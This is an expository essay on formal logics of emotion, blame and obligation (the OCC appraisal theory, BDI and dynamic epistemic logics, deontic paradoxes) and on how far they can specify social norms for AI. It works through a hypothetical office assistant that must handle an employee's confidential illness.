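# Formal Logics of Emotion and Blame as Specifications of Social Norms for AI

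## Social norms, appraisal and the logic of mental states

Formal logics of emotion are languages with exact rules of meaning, in which researchers can define what it takes for someone to be ashamed, angry or grateful. They grew out of computer science and philosophical logic in the early 2000s. Each definition is a formula that combines simpler attitudes. Shame, for example, is defined roughly as believing that one has done something and that it ought not to be done. Related logics define blame in terms of who had the ability to prevent an outcome.

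Many of the people who built these logics wanted believable characters. *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions* (Adam, Herzig and Longin, 2009) points to tutoring programs and on-screen conversational agents that engage their users better when they show some emotion. The definitions may also be useful for social norms, because people enforce informal rules largely through guilt and shame in the offender and anger and blame in everyone else. If a formula correctly specifies what a person has to believe and want in order to feel guilty, it may also specify part of what a machine has to represent in order to follow norms. The central question is whether that inference is sound.

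The rival approach is a learned preference model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to score possible responses or actions by how good they are. It needs no written account of guilt or of any norm, but engineers mostly have to judge its social competence by sampling its behaviour, whereas logicians can prove properties of a formula.

### Norms and what keeps them in place

A social norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a group expect each other to follow and disapprove of each other for breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), such rules cover theft and broken promises, but also how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk.

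What people usually do can differ from what they approve of, and the difference matters for anyone who wants a machine to learn norms by observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which a norm depends on two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. People prefer to conform on condition that they hold both. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a norm in this sense, since hardly anyone would stop on learning that the neighbours had.

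A norm can also exist with little visible compliance. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would find few and might conclude that no rule of sharing existed, even though the hunters went out alone to avoid that rule. Asking people for their own opinions does not settle whether a norm exists either. In one survey, every landlord was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Experiments reviewed in the same entry suggest that second-order beliefs, about what others think is right, are often what influence behaviour. A norm-following agent therefore seems to need beliefs about other people's beliefs as well as a list of rules.

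It is harder to establish how much enforcement depends on emotion. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* quotes a definition on which violations "typically engender *punitive attitudes*, like anger, condemnation, and blame", and on which these attitudes only sometimes lead to punitive behaviour. The best everyday evidence comes from *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, for which 257 Dutch participants reported 1,507 violations. They confronted offenders, gossiped about them or avoided them, and anger was associated with harsher punishment of all three kinds. The risks and benefits of punishing also mattered. People confronted an offender more readily when they valued that person or were themselves the victim, and gossiped about or avoided the offender more when the violation was severe or the offender had more power. These are correlations in self-reports, so they show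 that anger accompanies enforcement but not that it causes it.

Culture also shapes the form of the sanction. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* surveyed 22,863 people and found that in societies where people consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they consider gossip more appropriate. A definition of anger could therefore be correct in every culture without specifying what an angry person does next.

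The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people internalize the norms they grow up with, so that the prospect of breaking one brings guilt or shame and outside sanctions become unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is a poor general theory, because people adopt new norms quickly when they change jobs or marry, and new norms can form among strangers. Parsons's account may still describe moral rules that a person follows whatever others do.

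A more basic doubt comes from researchers who think that much norm-following needs no explicit mental rule. One proposal is that norms are stored as maps of reward, like those that reinforcement learning produces. Another is that some norms are patterns in social interaction that no individual represents. If either is right, a definition of guilt could be accurate and still not list what an agent needs to comply with norms. It would instead be relevant to the narrower skill of anticipating who will feel wronged and explaining why.

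### Appraisal and the OCC theory

Guilt and anger depend on how a person interprets a situation, which psychologists call appraisal. According to appraisal theories, emotions arise from a person's evaluation of an event against their goals and standards. *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 1988, revised 2022) gives the example of the football World Cup final, where both sides watch the same match but the winning side is elated and the losing side is devastated.

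Their theory, known as OCC after their initials, sorts emotions by what a person appraises and by the yardstick:

- People judge *events* by their goals. A driver who runs out of petrol on the motorway is distressed because being stranded is undesirable for him.
- They judge *actions* by standards. A concert-goer who realises that she has been whispering through the slow movement feels shame, and her neighbour feels reproach.
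- They judge *objects* by tastes. Someone who hates liquorice needs no event and no culprit for that.

Some emotions belong to two branches. Anger combines disapproval of what someone did with displeasure at the result, so it requires both a standard and a goal. Several emotions can also arise at once. Adam and colleagues imagine two friends who apply for the same job, which one of them gets after padding his CV. The appointment may leave the other disappointed, happy for his friend and reproachful all at once. This example is a useful test for a logic, because the formulas for the three emotions should be consistent with each other.

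The 1988 edition has 22 emotion types and the 2022 edition has 24. The 2022 edition also replaces the term "eliciting" conditions with "emergence" conditions, because its authors no longer regard emotions as dormant until something triggers them. Both editions claim only that someone who construes a situation in a certain way has the potential for a certain emotion. Whether the person feels it depends on intensity, and the theory does not explain why people construe things differently.

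*Designing emotional BDI agents* (Sánchez-López and Cerezo, 2019) attributes OCC's popularity among agent designers to its tree structure, which is simple to implement, and to its reliance on beliefs, desires and standards, which agent researchers had already studied. The paper also stresses that OCC covers how emotions arise but not how they affect later thinking. This gap matters for norm enforcement because the sanction comes after the anger.

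Ortony and colleagues write in their book that embarrassed people always believe others will see them as having broken a social norm. This is a belief about other people's beliefs about a norm. A flat list of goals and standards is not enough to express it, because that takes a language in which one attitude can be about another.

### A confidence at work

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that schedules work and answers staff questions. An employee tells the assistant in confidence that she is ill. She misses a deadline because of the illness, and her manager, who does not know she is ill, asks the assistant why.

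Two norms apply to the reply. People expect anyone told about someone's health in confidence to keep it private, and a manager who asks a fair question about work expects a straight answer. The employee has grounds for anger if the assistant gives the reason, and the manager has grounds for blame if it invents another and the manager finds out. Whether or not it feels anything, the assistant has to represent who knows what, who would object to what, and what each reply would change.

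### Belief, desire and obligation as sets of worlds

Logicians say that an agent believes p when p is true in every situation, or possible world, that the agent has not ruled out. The idea goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, and *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard version. A model has a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true in each, and, for every agent, a relation that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there.

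In a model with two worlds, the employee is ill in the actual world $w$ and well in $v$. The manager cannot tell the worlds apart, so from $w$ the manager considers both possible and believes neither that the employee is ill nor that she is well. The assistant has heard the news, so it considers only $w$ possible from $w$ (and only $v$ from $v$). In $w$, it therefore believes that she is ill.

Beliefs about beliefs need no new definitions. The statement "the assistant knows whether she is ill" is true in $w$, where the assistant is sure of illness, and in $v$, where the assistant is sure of health. The manager considers only these two worlds, so the manager believes that the assistant knows. This conflicts with the story, in which the manager is not supposed to have heard of the confidence, so the model needs more than two worlds to represent the secret.

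Adam and colleagues treat desire and obligation in exactly the same way as belief, with a different set of worlds each time. Their main operators are these, where $i$ is an agent, $\alpha$ something the agent does and $\varphi$ any statement:

| Formula | Reading | True at a world when $\varphi$ holds in |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\varphi$ | $i$ believes $\varphi$ | every world $i$ considers possible there |
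| $\mathrm{Des}_i\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is desirable for $i$ | every world compatible with what $i$ finds desirable |
| $\mathrm{Idl}\,\varphi$ | ideally, $\varphi$ | every ideal world |
| $\mathrm{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ | after $i$ does $\alpha$, $\varphi$ | every world that results from $i$ doing $\alpha$ |

Suppose the manager would like the employee to be well. Then only $v$ is compatible with what the manager finds desirable, so $\mathrm{Des}_m\,\neg\mathit{ill}$ is true at $w$, where $m$ is the manager and $\neg$ means "not". No rule requires or forbids illness, so both worlds count as ideal, and neither $\mathrm{Idl}\,\mathit{ill}$ nor $\mathrm{Idl}\,\neg\mathit{ill}$ is true.

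Each operator has constraints. An agent always considers at least one world possible, which keeps its beliefs consistent, and it is aware of what it does and does not believe. The actual world need not be among those it considers possible, so its beliefs can be false. An agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it reasons perfectly, which no real person does.

The constraint on ideals requires at least one ideal world, and whatever is ideal holds in all ideal worlds. In the office case, if ideally the assistant keeps the illness from the manager and ideally it gives the manager the true reason for the delay, then some ideal world must contain both. No such world exists, because the illness is the true reason, so the model cannot include both norms in that form. Adam and colleagues defend the constraint on the ground that law, morals and habits are in principle coherent.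 They more readily admit that the same rule gives an odd result for desire: if someone finds marrying Ann desirable and marrying Beth desirable, the model implies that they find bigamy desirable. One repair for the assistant is to weaken the candour norm from "give the true reason" to "say nothing false". An ideal world then exists in which the assistant declines to answer.

The $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator also captures less than a social norm does. It covers laws, manners and morals alike and does not record whose expectations support them. Nesting it inside belief operators expresses some of these expectations. For example, $\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Bel}_j\,\mathrm{Idl}\,\varphi$ means that $i$ believes that $j$ believes that ideally $\varphi$, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. But the logic does not make the existence of the norm depend on such beliefs. It also keeps ideals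 fixed over time, which is harmless for a short dialogue but unsuitable for the norm about smoking in public, since that norm shifted within a few years.

Logics of this family are called BDI logics, for belief, desire and intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman added intention in the 1980s, arguing that it is a commitment and not merely a strong wish. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, describe how the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque then defined intention in terms of simpler parts. Their agent intends $\varphi$ when it prefers that $\varphi$ come about, believes $\varphi$ is false now, will keep the goal until it is achieved or seems unachievable, and believes that some action of its own will achieve it. Bratman had rejected any such reduction. The logics of emotion similarly assume that guilt and anger can be defined in terms of simpler parts, and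 critics can likewise object that something is lost. Adam and colleagues leave out intention because the OCC conditions do not mention it.

### Actions, announcements and secrets

The "after" operator describes the effects of actions. With $a$ for the assistant, $\mathrm{After}_{a:\mathit{disclose}}\,\mathrm{Bel}_m\,\mathit{ill}$ means that after the assistant discloses the illness, the manager believes that $\mathit{ill}$ is true. Adam and colleagues assume that time is linear, so each world has a successor only for what actually happens next. If the assistant in fact stays silent, no world results from disclosure, and the formula is vacuously true, as is any other formula that begins with the same operator. The agent can believe that several futures are possible, but the logic cannot express counterfactuals such as "if I had told the manager, things would have gone differently", which regret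 and blame for inaction seem to require.

A second assumption is that actions are public, meaning that every agent notices every action. The manager would then know that the employee had told the assistant, so the assistant would have nothing to keep confidential.

Dynamic epistemic logic, in which actions and messages change the model of what each agent knows or believes, drops this assumption. The simplest case is still a public one, a truthful announcement that everyone trusts. One models it by deleting the worlds in which the announced sentence is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) writes $[F!]G$ for "after the public announcement of $F$, $G$ is true". The formula holds at a world if $F$ is false there, or if $G$ holds there once the not-$F$ worlds are deleted. If the employee tells the whole office that she is ill, $v$ is deleted. Everyone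 then believes that she is ill, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on.

Private messages also require modelling the event itself in the same way as the situation, by listing what might have happened and who can tell which possibility occurred. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki developed this method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains it with an example in which two people each hold a red or white card, and one may have peeked at the other's.

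Before the employee confides in the assistant, neither the assistant nor the manager can tell $w$ from $v$. Two events are then possible. In $t$ the employee tells the assistant that she is ill, which, if she is honest, can happen only in $w$. In $n$ nobody says anything, which can happen in either world. The assistant can tell $t$ from $n$, but the manager cannot. Pairing each world with the events possible in it gives three new worlds: $(w,t)$, $(w,n)$ and $(v,n)$. In $(w,t)$, the actual world, the assistant is sure that the employee is ill. In the other two it cannot tell whether she is ill. The new model can represent the secret, which the two-world model could not, because the manager cannot tell the three worlds apart and so knows neither whether the employee is ill nor whether the assistant has heard anything.

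When the manager asks, the assistant truthfully replies that it knows whether the employee is ill but may not say. This reply is a public announcement. It is false in $(w,n)$ and $(v,n)$, which eliminates both worlds and leaves only the one in which the employee is ill, so the manager learns that she is ill. If the manager had thought it equally possible that the employee had told the assistant she was well, a fourth world would have survived the announcement, and the same reply would not have revealed whether she was ill.

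The method fails when someone learns something they had not considered possible. Suppose the manager never suspected that the employee had confided in anyone, and so considered only the two worlds in which the employee had told no one. The assistant's reply deletes both. The manager is left with no possible worlds and so, by the truth condition for belief, now believes every sentence. Real managers would revise their beliefs, and modeling this requires adding an account of belief revision to the logic.

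## Twenty emotions defined by belief, desire and ideals

Adam and colleagues define twenty of the 22 OCC emotions with operators for belief, desire, ideals and action. They leave out love and hate, which depend on the properties of objects and would need a richer logic. Each emotion term abbreviates a longer formula. "Shame", for example, stands for a formula about what the agent believes, expects and holds to be ideal. Anyone who accepts the axioms and definitions must therefore accept all their consequences, some of which are surprising.

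### The remaining operators

The definitions also need to express probability and the past. $\mathrm{Prob}_i\,\varphi$ means that agent $i$ considers $\varphi$ more probable than not. An agent considers everything it believes probable, and it never considers both $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ probable. But it can consider two statements probable without considering their conjunction probable. For example, someone about to roll a die thinks it will probably show four or less and will probably show three or more, but not that it will probably show a three or a four.

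The logic defines "probable" without numbers. Each agent has a collection of sets of worlds, any two of which overlap, and $\varphi$ is probable for the agent when it is true in every world of at least one of these sets. Such a set can contain fewer than half of the worlds the agent considers possible, so the formal condition is somewhat weaker than "more probable than not".

$\mathrm{Before}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ is the mirror image of the "after" operator: $\varphi$ was true before $i$ did $\alpha$. Both operators are vacuously true when $i$ does not do $\alpha$ at all, so most of the definitions use two stronger forms:

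$$\mathrm{Happens}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi := \neg\mathrm{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Done}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi := \neg\mathrm{Before}_{i:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi$$

$\mathrm{Happens}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ means that $i$ is about to do $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ will be true afterwards. $\mathrm{Done}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ means that $i$ has just done $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ was true beforehand. The symbol $\top$ stands for a statement that is always true, so $\mathrm{Done}_{i:\alpha}\top$ means that $i$ has just done $\alpha$.

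Actions are always intentional in this logic, so a sneeze counts as an event, and agents cannot be ashamed of events. The formula $\mathrm{Idl}_i\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Idl}\,\varphi$ and expresses a norm that agent $i$ has internalized.

### Joy, hope and other people's fortunes

The simplest definitions are these:

$$\mathrm{Joy}_i\,\varphi := \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Des}_i\,\varphi$$

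$$\mathrm{Hope}_i\,\varphi := \mathrm{Prob}_i\,\varphi \wedge \neg\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Des}_i\,\varphi$$

An agent feels joy about $\varphi$ if it believes $\varphi$ and finds $\varphi$ desirable. It hopes for $\varphi$ if it considers $\varphi$ probable but is not sure of it, and finds it desirable. If the agent instead finds $\neg\varphi$ desirable, joy becomes distress and hope becomes fear. Hope can be about the past, so the employee in the office case can hope that the assistant said nothing yesterday. Because hope requires probability, a patient who gives himself one chance in ten of recovery does not hope to recover on this definition, and only fears that he will not.

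Twelve of the twenty emotions concern events and come in six pairs:

| Emotions | What $i$ believes or expects | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, distress | $\varphi$ is true | $i$ finds $\varphi$ desirable, or $\neg\varphi$ |
| Hope, fear | $\varphi$ is probable but not certain | $i$ finds $\varphi$ desirable, or $\neg\varphi$ |
| Satisfaction, fear confirmed | $\varphi$ is true, and $i$ once expected $\varphi$ | $i$ finds $\varphi$ desirable, or $\neg\varphi$ |
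| Relief, disappointment | $\varphi$ is true, and $i$ once expected $\neg\varphi$ | $i$ finds $\varphi$ desirable, or $\neg\varphi$ |
| Happy for, resentment | $\varphi$ is true and desirable for $j$ | $i$ finds it desirable that $j$ believes $\varphi$, or that $j$ does not |
| Gloating, sorry for | $\varphi$ is true and undesirable for $j$ | $i$ finds it desirable that $j$ believes $\varphi$, or that $j$ does not |

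The case of the two friends who applied for the same job tests these formulas. The formulas for the loser's three emotions are consistent with each other, as they should be, but they have an odd consequence. Disappointment implies that the loser finds it desirable that his friend not get the job, and being happy for his friend implies that he finds it desirable that his friend *believe* he got it. Because desires combine in this logic, the loser also finds it desirable that his friend wrongly believe he has the job.

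The oddity arises because Adam and colleagues use "$j$ believes $\varphi$" to represent $\varphi$ happening to $j$. Under this representation, a doctor who is sorry for a patient finds it desirable that the patient not believe the diagnosis. This notion of sympathy is awkward for an assistant that also has to be candid.

### Pride, shame, reproach and anger

The remaining eight emotions involve norms. Shame has this definition:

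$$\mathrm{Shame}_i(i{:}\alpha,\varphi) := \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Done}_{i:\alpha}\big(\mathrm{Idl}_i\,\neg\mathrm{Happens}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Prob}_i\,\mathrm{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi\big) \wedge \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\varphi$$

In words, $i$ believes that it has just done $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ is now true. It also believes that, just before, it held that ideally it would not do $\alpha$ with result $\varphi$, and thought $\alpha$ would probably not lead to $\varphi$. Pride has the same formula, with $\mathrm{Idl}_i\,\mathrm{Happens}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ in place of $\mathrm{Idl}_i\,\neg\mathrm{Happens}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$.

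Reproach, $\mathrm{Reproach}_{i,j}(j{:}\alpha,\varphi)$, has the same formula as shame, except that another agent's action replaces one's own. Agent $j$ acts, and $i$ judges the action by $i$'s own ideals and expectations. Admiration differs from pride in the same way.

An agent satisfies the probability clause if it thought the action would turn out differently. It also satisfies the clause if it thought the action would probably not occur, because "after" is vacuously true of actions that do not take place. For example, a rich woman who shoplifts a dress is ashamed of the theft itself, which nobody expected of her, so the result in her formula is just $\top$. When a husband comes home from the shop having forgotten the dinner, the trip was expected but its result, the missing groceries, was not.

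Anger adds distress to reproach:

$$\mathrm{Anger}_{i,j}(j{:}\alpha,\varphi) := \mathrm{Reproach}_{i,j}(j{:}\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \mathrm{Distress}_i\,\varphi$$

Similarly, gratitude is admiration with joy, remorse is shame with distress, and gratification is pride with joy.

In the office case, suppose the assistant tells the manager about the illness, and let $k$ mean that the manager knows of it. The employee reproaches the assistant if she believes it has just told the manager and had thought beforehand that ideally it would not and probably would not. She is angry if she also believes $k$ and finds $\neg k$ desirable. If she had been wondering how to break the news and does not mind that the manager knows, she reproaches the assistant without being angry. If she does mind but knows of no norm against telling, she is distressed but reproaches nobody. These distinctions seem right, and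 an assistant that could draw them would better understand what it owes her.

The assistant could also draw these conclusions in advance. Adam and colleagues prove that if an agent hopes it will not do $\alpha$ with result $\varphi$, and holds that ideally it would not, then it is ashamed after doing $\alpha$ and seeing $\varphi$. The same steps work for reproach. The assistant can therefore derive from the employee's present hopes and ideals that she will reproach it if it tells. *Logical Modeling of Emotions for Ambient Intelligence* argues that systems which adapt to their users need this ability to anticipate how their actions will make people feel.

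### Three theorems about norms

An agent $i$ can believe that $j$ reproaches it for an action without being ashamed. Adam and colleagues give the example of a pupil who does not mind when a teacher reproaches him for wearing unauthorised clothes. Their proof sketch appeals to the pupil's desires, which the definition of shame does not mention, but the theorem is correct. To prove it, one only needs a model in which the pupil does not believe in a dress code but believes that the teacher does.

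This is a welcome result for norm-following, since a person's own standards can differ from the standards others apply to them. However, at each world the logic has only one set of ideal worlds, shared by everyone. If the teacher believes the clothes violate an ideal and the pupil believes they do not, one of them is mistaken. The logic therefore cannot represent two groups with different dress codes, each correct about its own.

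An agent cannot feel both pride and shame about the same result of the same action. Pride requires the agent to have believed that ideally it would do $\alpha$ with result $\varphi$, and shame requires it to have believed that ideally it would not. The axioms for belief and ideals rule out holding both beliefs. By the same argument, nobody can both admire and reproach someone for the same result.

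In this logic, agents are always aware of their emotions. An agent is ashamed if and only if it believes that it is ashamed, and it is not ashamed if and only if it believes that it is not. The theorem covers all twenty emotions, because each one consists of beliefs, probabilities and desires that the agent can introspect. This could be an advantage for a machine built on the definitions, since it could always report its own state. The assumption is much less plausible for people, because it implies that someone who sincerely denies being angry is not angry. An assistant that relied on it would misread many tense conversations.

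### When two norms conflict

The $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator obeys standard deontic logic, a logic of obligation. Its principles are that every logical truth is ideal, that whatever follows from ideal things is ideal, and that $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ are never both ideal. In the office case, the last principle prevents a single model from containing both the norm of candour and the norm of confidentiality.

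Let $t$ mean that the manager has the true reason for the delay, and treat it as settled that the illness is the reason, so that $t$ implies $k$. The candour norm $\mathrm{Idl}\,t$ then yields $\mathrm{Idl}\,k$, which contradicts the confidentiality norm $\mathrm{Idl}\,\neg k$. Every formula follows from a contradiction, so a specification with both norms would entail, for example, that the assistant ideally deletes the payroll. If the illness is not treated as settled, both norms can hold in a model where, in every ideal world, the employee is well and the manager learns some other reason for the delay. But the norms then give no guidance on a day when she is ill.

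Adam and colleagues handle mixed feelings by splitting an event into several consequences and judging each separately. When a friend dies after a long and painful illness, the loss is undesirable and the end of the suffering is desirable, so sadness and relief have different objects. The same method works for actions. For example, the assistant might ideally answer the manager in a way that lets the manager plan the week, and ideally not answer in a way that makes $k$ true. These ideals are compatible, since the assistant could say that the work will be ready on Thursday. If it reveals the illness instead, it can be proud that the manager can now plan and ashamed that the manager knows.

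Splitting does not help if the candour norm requires the true reason itself, because an answer that results in $t$ also results in $k$, and the contradiction returns. Splitting works for actions that are right in one respect and wrong in another, where some better action would have been right in both. It does not help in the harder case, where an agent has to break one norm to keep the other.

The principle that whatever follows from ideal things is ideal leads to odd conclusions even without a conflict. Adam and colleagues illustrate the operator with the norm that ideally one helps somebody in distress. But helping somebody in distress implies that somebody is in distress, so by this principle, ideally somebody is in distress. Philosophers call this the Good Samaritan paradox. In Ross's paradox, named after the legal theorist Alf Ross, if ideally one posts a letter, then ideally one posts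 it or burns it.

Ross's paradox also arises for the emotions. Suppose a woman jumps into a river to save a child, with little chance of success. She fails and, by a freak accident, injures a swimmer. She held that ideally her jump would save the child, and therefore that ideally it would save the child or injure a swimmer. She thought it improbable that either would happen, and now believes that one has. By the definition of pride, she is proud that her jump saved the child or injured a swimmer. Nobody would design an agent to look for such results, but a program that derives emotions automatically from the formulas would need a rule to exclude them.

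### Duties that arise only after a breach

Many social norms, such as apologising, owning up and repairing the damage, apply once someone has broken another norm. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such norms badly. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. In ordinary language, these four statements are consistent.

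In the office version, let $d$ mean that the assistant discloses the illness, and $w$ that it tells the employee it has done so.

1. $\mathrm{Idl}\,\neg d$: ideally it does not disclose.
2. $\mathrm{Idl}\,(\neg d \rightarrow \neg w)$: ideally, if it does not disclose, it does not tell her that it has.
3. $d \rightarrow \mathrm{Idl}\,w$: if it does disclose, ideally it tells her.
4. $d$: it discloses.

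Lines 1 and 2 imply $\mathrm{Idl}\,\neg w$, while lines 3 and 4 imply $\mathrm{Idl}\,w$, so the set is inconsistent. Yet any reasonable privacy policy contains rules like the first three, and the fourth will eventually hold in any realistic deployment.

Writing line 3 as $\mathrm{Idl}\,(d \rightarrow w)$ instead removes the contradiction, but only because the new line already follows from line 1. The assistant doesn't disclose in any ideal world, so "if it discloses, it tells her" is vacuously true in all of them. "If it discloses, it covers it up" is vacuously true for the same reason, so the logic supports owning up and covering up equally.

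Another obstacle is that ideals are fixed in the logic of Adam and colleagues. If $\mathrm{Idl}\,w$ is true after the disclosure, it was already true before it, when there was nothing to admit. This is a problem even for a short dialogue, which can include both a breach and an apology. Deontic logic usually handles duties after a breach by ranking worlds from better to worse and considering the best worlds that contain the breach. This approach would require a different $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator, but none of the twenty definitions would need to change much.

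### The shameless repeat offender

Adam and colleagues include the unexpectedness clause because people often obey the law without feeling proud, and often break rules without feeling ashamed. The clause has a consequence that they do not draw, but which follows from their axioms in a few steps. Suppose that just before acting, the agent considers it probable that it will do $\alpha$ with result $\varphi$:

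1. $\mathrm{Prob}_i\,\mathrm{Happens}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ (assumption)
2. $\mathrm{Prob}_i\,\neg\mathrm{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi$ (definition of $\mathrm{Happens}$)
3. $\neg\mathrm{Prob}_i\,\mathrm{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi$ (a statement and its negation are never both probable)

Shame requires the agent to believe that $\mathrm{Prob}_i\,\mathrm{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\neg\varphi$ held just before the action, meaning that it expected $\neg\varphi$ to hold afterward. Agents in this logic remember what they expected, so an agent that did not expect $\neg\varphi$ does not believe that it did, and it is not ashamed. A habitual thief who expects to steal again therefore feels no shame about the theft, however firmly he believes that stealing is wrong.

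The same holds for reproach, and so for anger, which contains reproach. Under these definitions, if everyone in the office expects the assistant to leak secrets, nobody reproaches it when it does, so an agent could escape all sanctions by acquiring a bad enough reputation. This is close to backwards as a specification of social norms. People may well be less surprised by a known offender, but they usually still blame him.

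The clause does not reliably achieve even this. Suppose the thief takes a coat and a lorry backfires as he leaves. Ideally he would not have ended up with the coat, so ideally he would not have ended up with it while a lorry backfired. Before the theft he thought this combination improbable, and now he believes it has occurred. He therefore meets all the conditions for shame about having the coat and the lorry having backfired, but he satisfies no formula for shame about having the coat alone.

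The problem seems to be that in the OCC theory, deviation from expectations makes pride or shame *stronger*, but the logic doesn't represent the strength of emotions, so it makes deviation a condition for having the emotion at all. Without this condition, the thief would count as ashamed. But people who regard stopping at red lights as ideal would also count as proud every time they stopped at one, which Adam and colleagues wanted to avoid.

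### Gaps in cause, time and acceptance

The logic cannot express that an action *caused* a result. Adam and colleagues say that their definitions make sense only when the agent believes that, had it not acted, the result would probably be false. The language has no counterfactuals, so whoever applies the definitions has to check this condition by hand. Without that check, a coincidence can satisfy the definitions. Suppose the employee holds that ideally the manager never finds out. The assistant sends a routine calendar reminder, and at that moment the employee's sister rings the manager with the news. The employee's beliefs then satisfy the formula for reproaching the assistant for the reminder. Other logics can express "could have done otherwise", but their models are more complicated.

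The emotions also have no intensity, so irritation and rage are the same thing, and they do not fade. Adam and colleagues concede that joy can last forever if its conditions remain true. Shame and anger, however, end too soon. Their formulas contain $\mathrm{Done}$, which is true only immediately after an action, and every action takes one time step. As soon as somebody does something else, the assistant has no longer "just" disclosed the illness, and the employee's anger is gone. Even dialling the complaints office counts as an action, so her anger ends before she can complain. This would matter to anyone who used the formula to predict sanctions.

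As a further simplification, the logic equates the norms an agent knows with those it accepts, by defining $\mathrm{Idl}_i\,\varphi$ as the belief that ideally $\varphi$. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that in reality people do not adopt every ideal they know of as one of their own values. In the logic, the pupil with the unauthorised clothes can be ignorant of the dress code, disbelieve in it, or have expected to break it, but cannot know the ideal and not care about it.

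Adam and colleagues write that someone can feel ashamed on realising that an earlier action was wrong, even if they did not know this at the time. Their formula does not allow this in ordinary cases, because $\mathrm{Idl}_i$ stands inside $\mathrm{Done}$ and so refers to what the agent believed *before* the action. An agent with a good memory knows that it did not believe then that the action was wrong. Replacing $\mathrm{Idl}_i$ with plain $\mathrm{Idl}$ fixes this, since the agent then only has to believe now that the action was wrong at the time.

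### Emotions as signals about plans

Meyer's earlier account, in *Reasoning about Emotional Agents* (2004), is instead based on KARO, a logic of agents' knowledge, abilities, actions and goals. Adam and colleagues report that it has rules for only four emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear), that all four depend on how the agent's plans are going, and that the logic has no operator for social standards. It therefore cannot define pride or shame, and its definition of anger requires neither a norm nor someone to blame. This was reasonable for Meyer's purpose, which was to give a description that makes sense for artificial agents, not to reproduce the psychology exactly.

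*Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2007) traces the four emotions to a theory by the psychologists Keith Oatley and Jennifer Jenkins, and extends KARO to all 22 OCC types. It still focuses mainly on the agent's own decisions. An agent hopes its plan will succeed, begins to fear failure when a step goes wrong, and may drop the plan once the fear exceeds the hope.

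This requires degrees of emotion, which Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer define in *A Formal Model of Emotions*. Each emotion has a potential, which depends on factors such as how desirable the event was, and a threshold, which depends on mood. Its initial intensity is the potential minus the threshold, or zero if that is negative. The intensity then falls along an S-shaped curve and reaches zero after a finite time. They leave open how to calculate potentials and thresholds, which is probably the hardest part. *A Probabilistic Formalization of the OCC Event-Based Emotions* also addresses intensity, using a probabilistic logic.

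### Praise and blame without ideals

In *A formal model of emotion triggers*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2011) formalize the OCC theory in three stages. They first define the emotions using seventeen basic notions, such as perceiving an action or finding it blameworthy, without specifying what these notions mean. They then define about half of the notions in a logic of belief and action, and finally add goals from KARO to interpret most of the rest. Someone who dislikes the later stages can replace them and keep the first. In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues similarly recommend stating emotion theories in formal languages that do not depend on any one implementation.

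The skeleton separates what *triggers* an emotion from what it is like to *have* one. Steunebrink and colleagues think that the earlier logic confuses the two, and that this makes its theorem about awareness hard to assess, since people often know what they feel without knowing what set it off. They mark triggers with a superscript $T$, and define the trigger for anger as follows:

$$\mathrm{Anger}^T_i(j{:}a,c) := \mathrm{Past}\,\mathrm{Reproach}^T_i(j{:}a) \wedge \mathrm{Past}\,\mathrm{Distress}^T_i(c) \wedge \mathrm{PerceiveRelated}_i(j{:}a,c)$$

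An agent becomes angry when it has at some point had reason both to reproach $j$ for action $a$ and to be distressed about consequence $c$, and now perceives that $a$ and $c$ are related. Suppose the employee learns on Monday that the assistant disclosed her illness, on Wednesday that she has lost an important client, and on Friday that the manager reassigned the client on hearing of the illness. She becomes angry about the client on Friday. The earlier logic rules out this anger, because by Friday the disclosure is no longer the last thing that happened.

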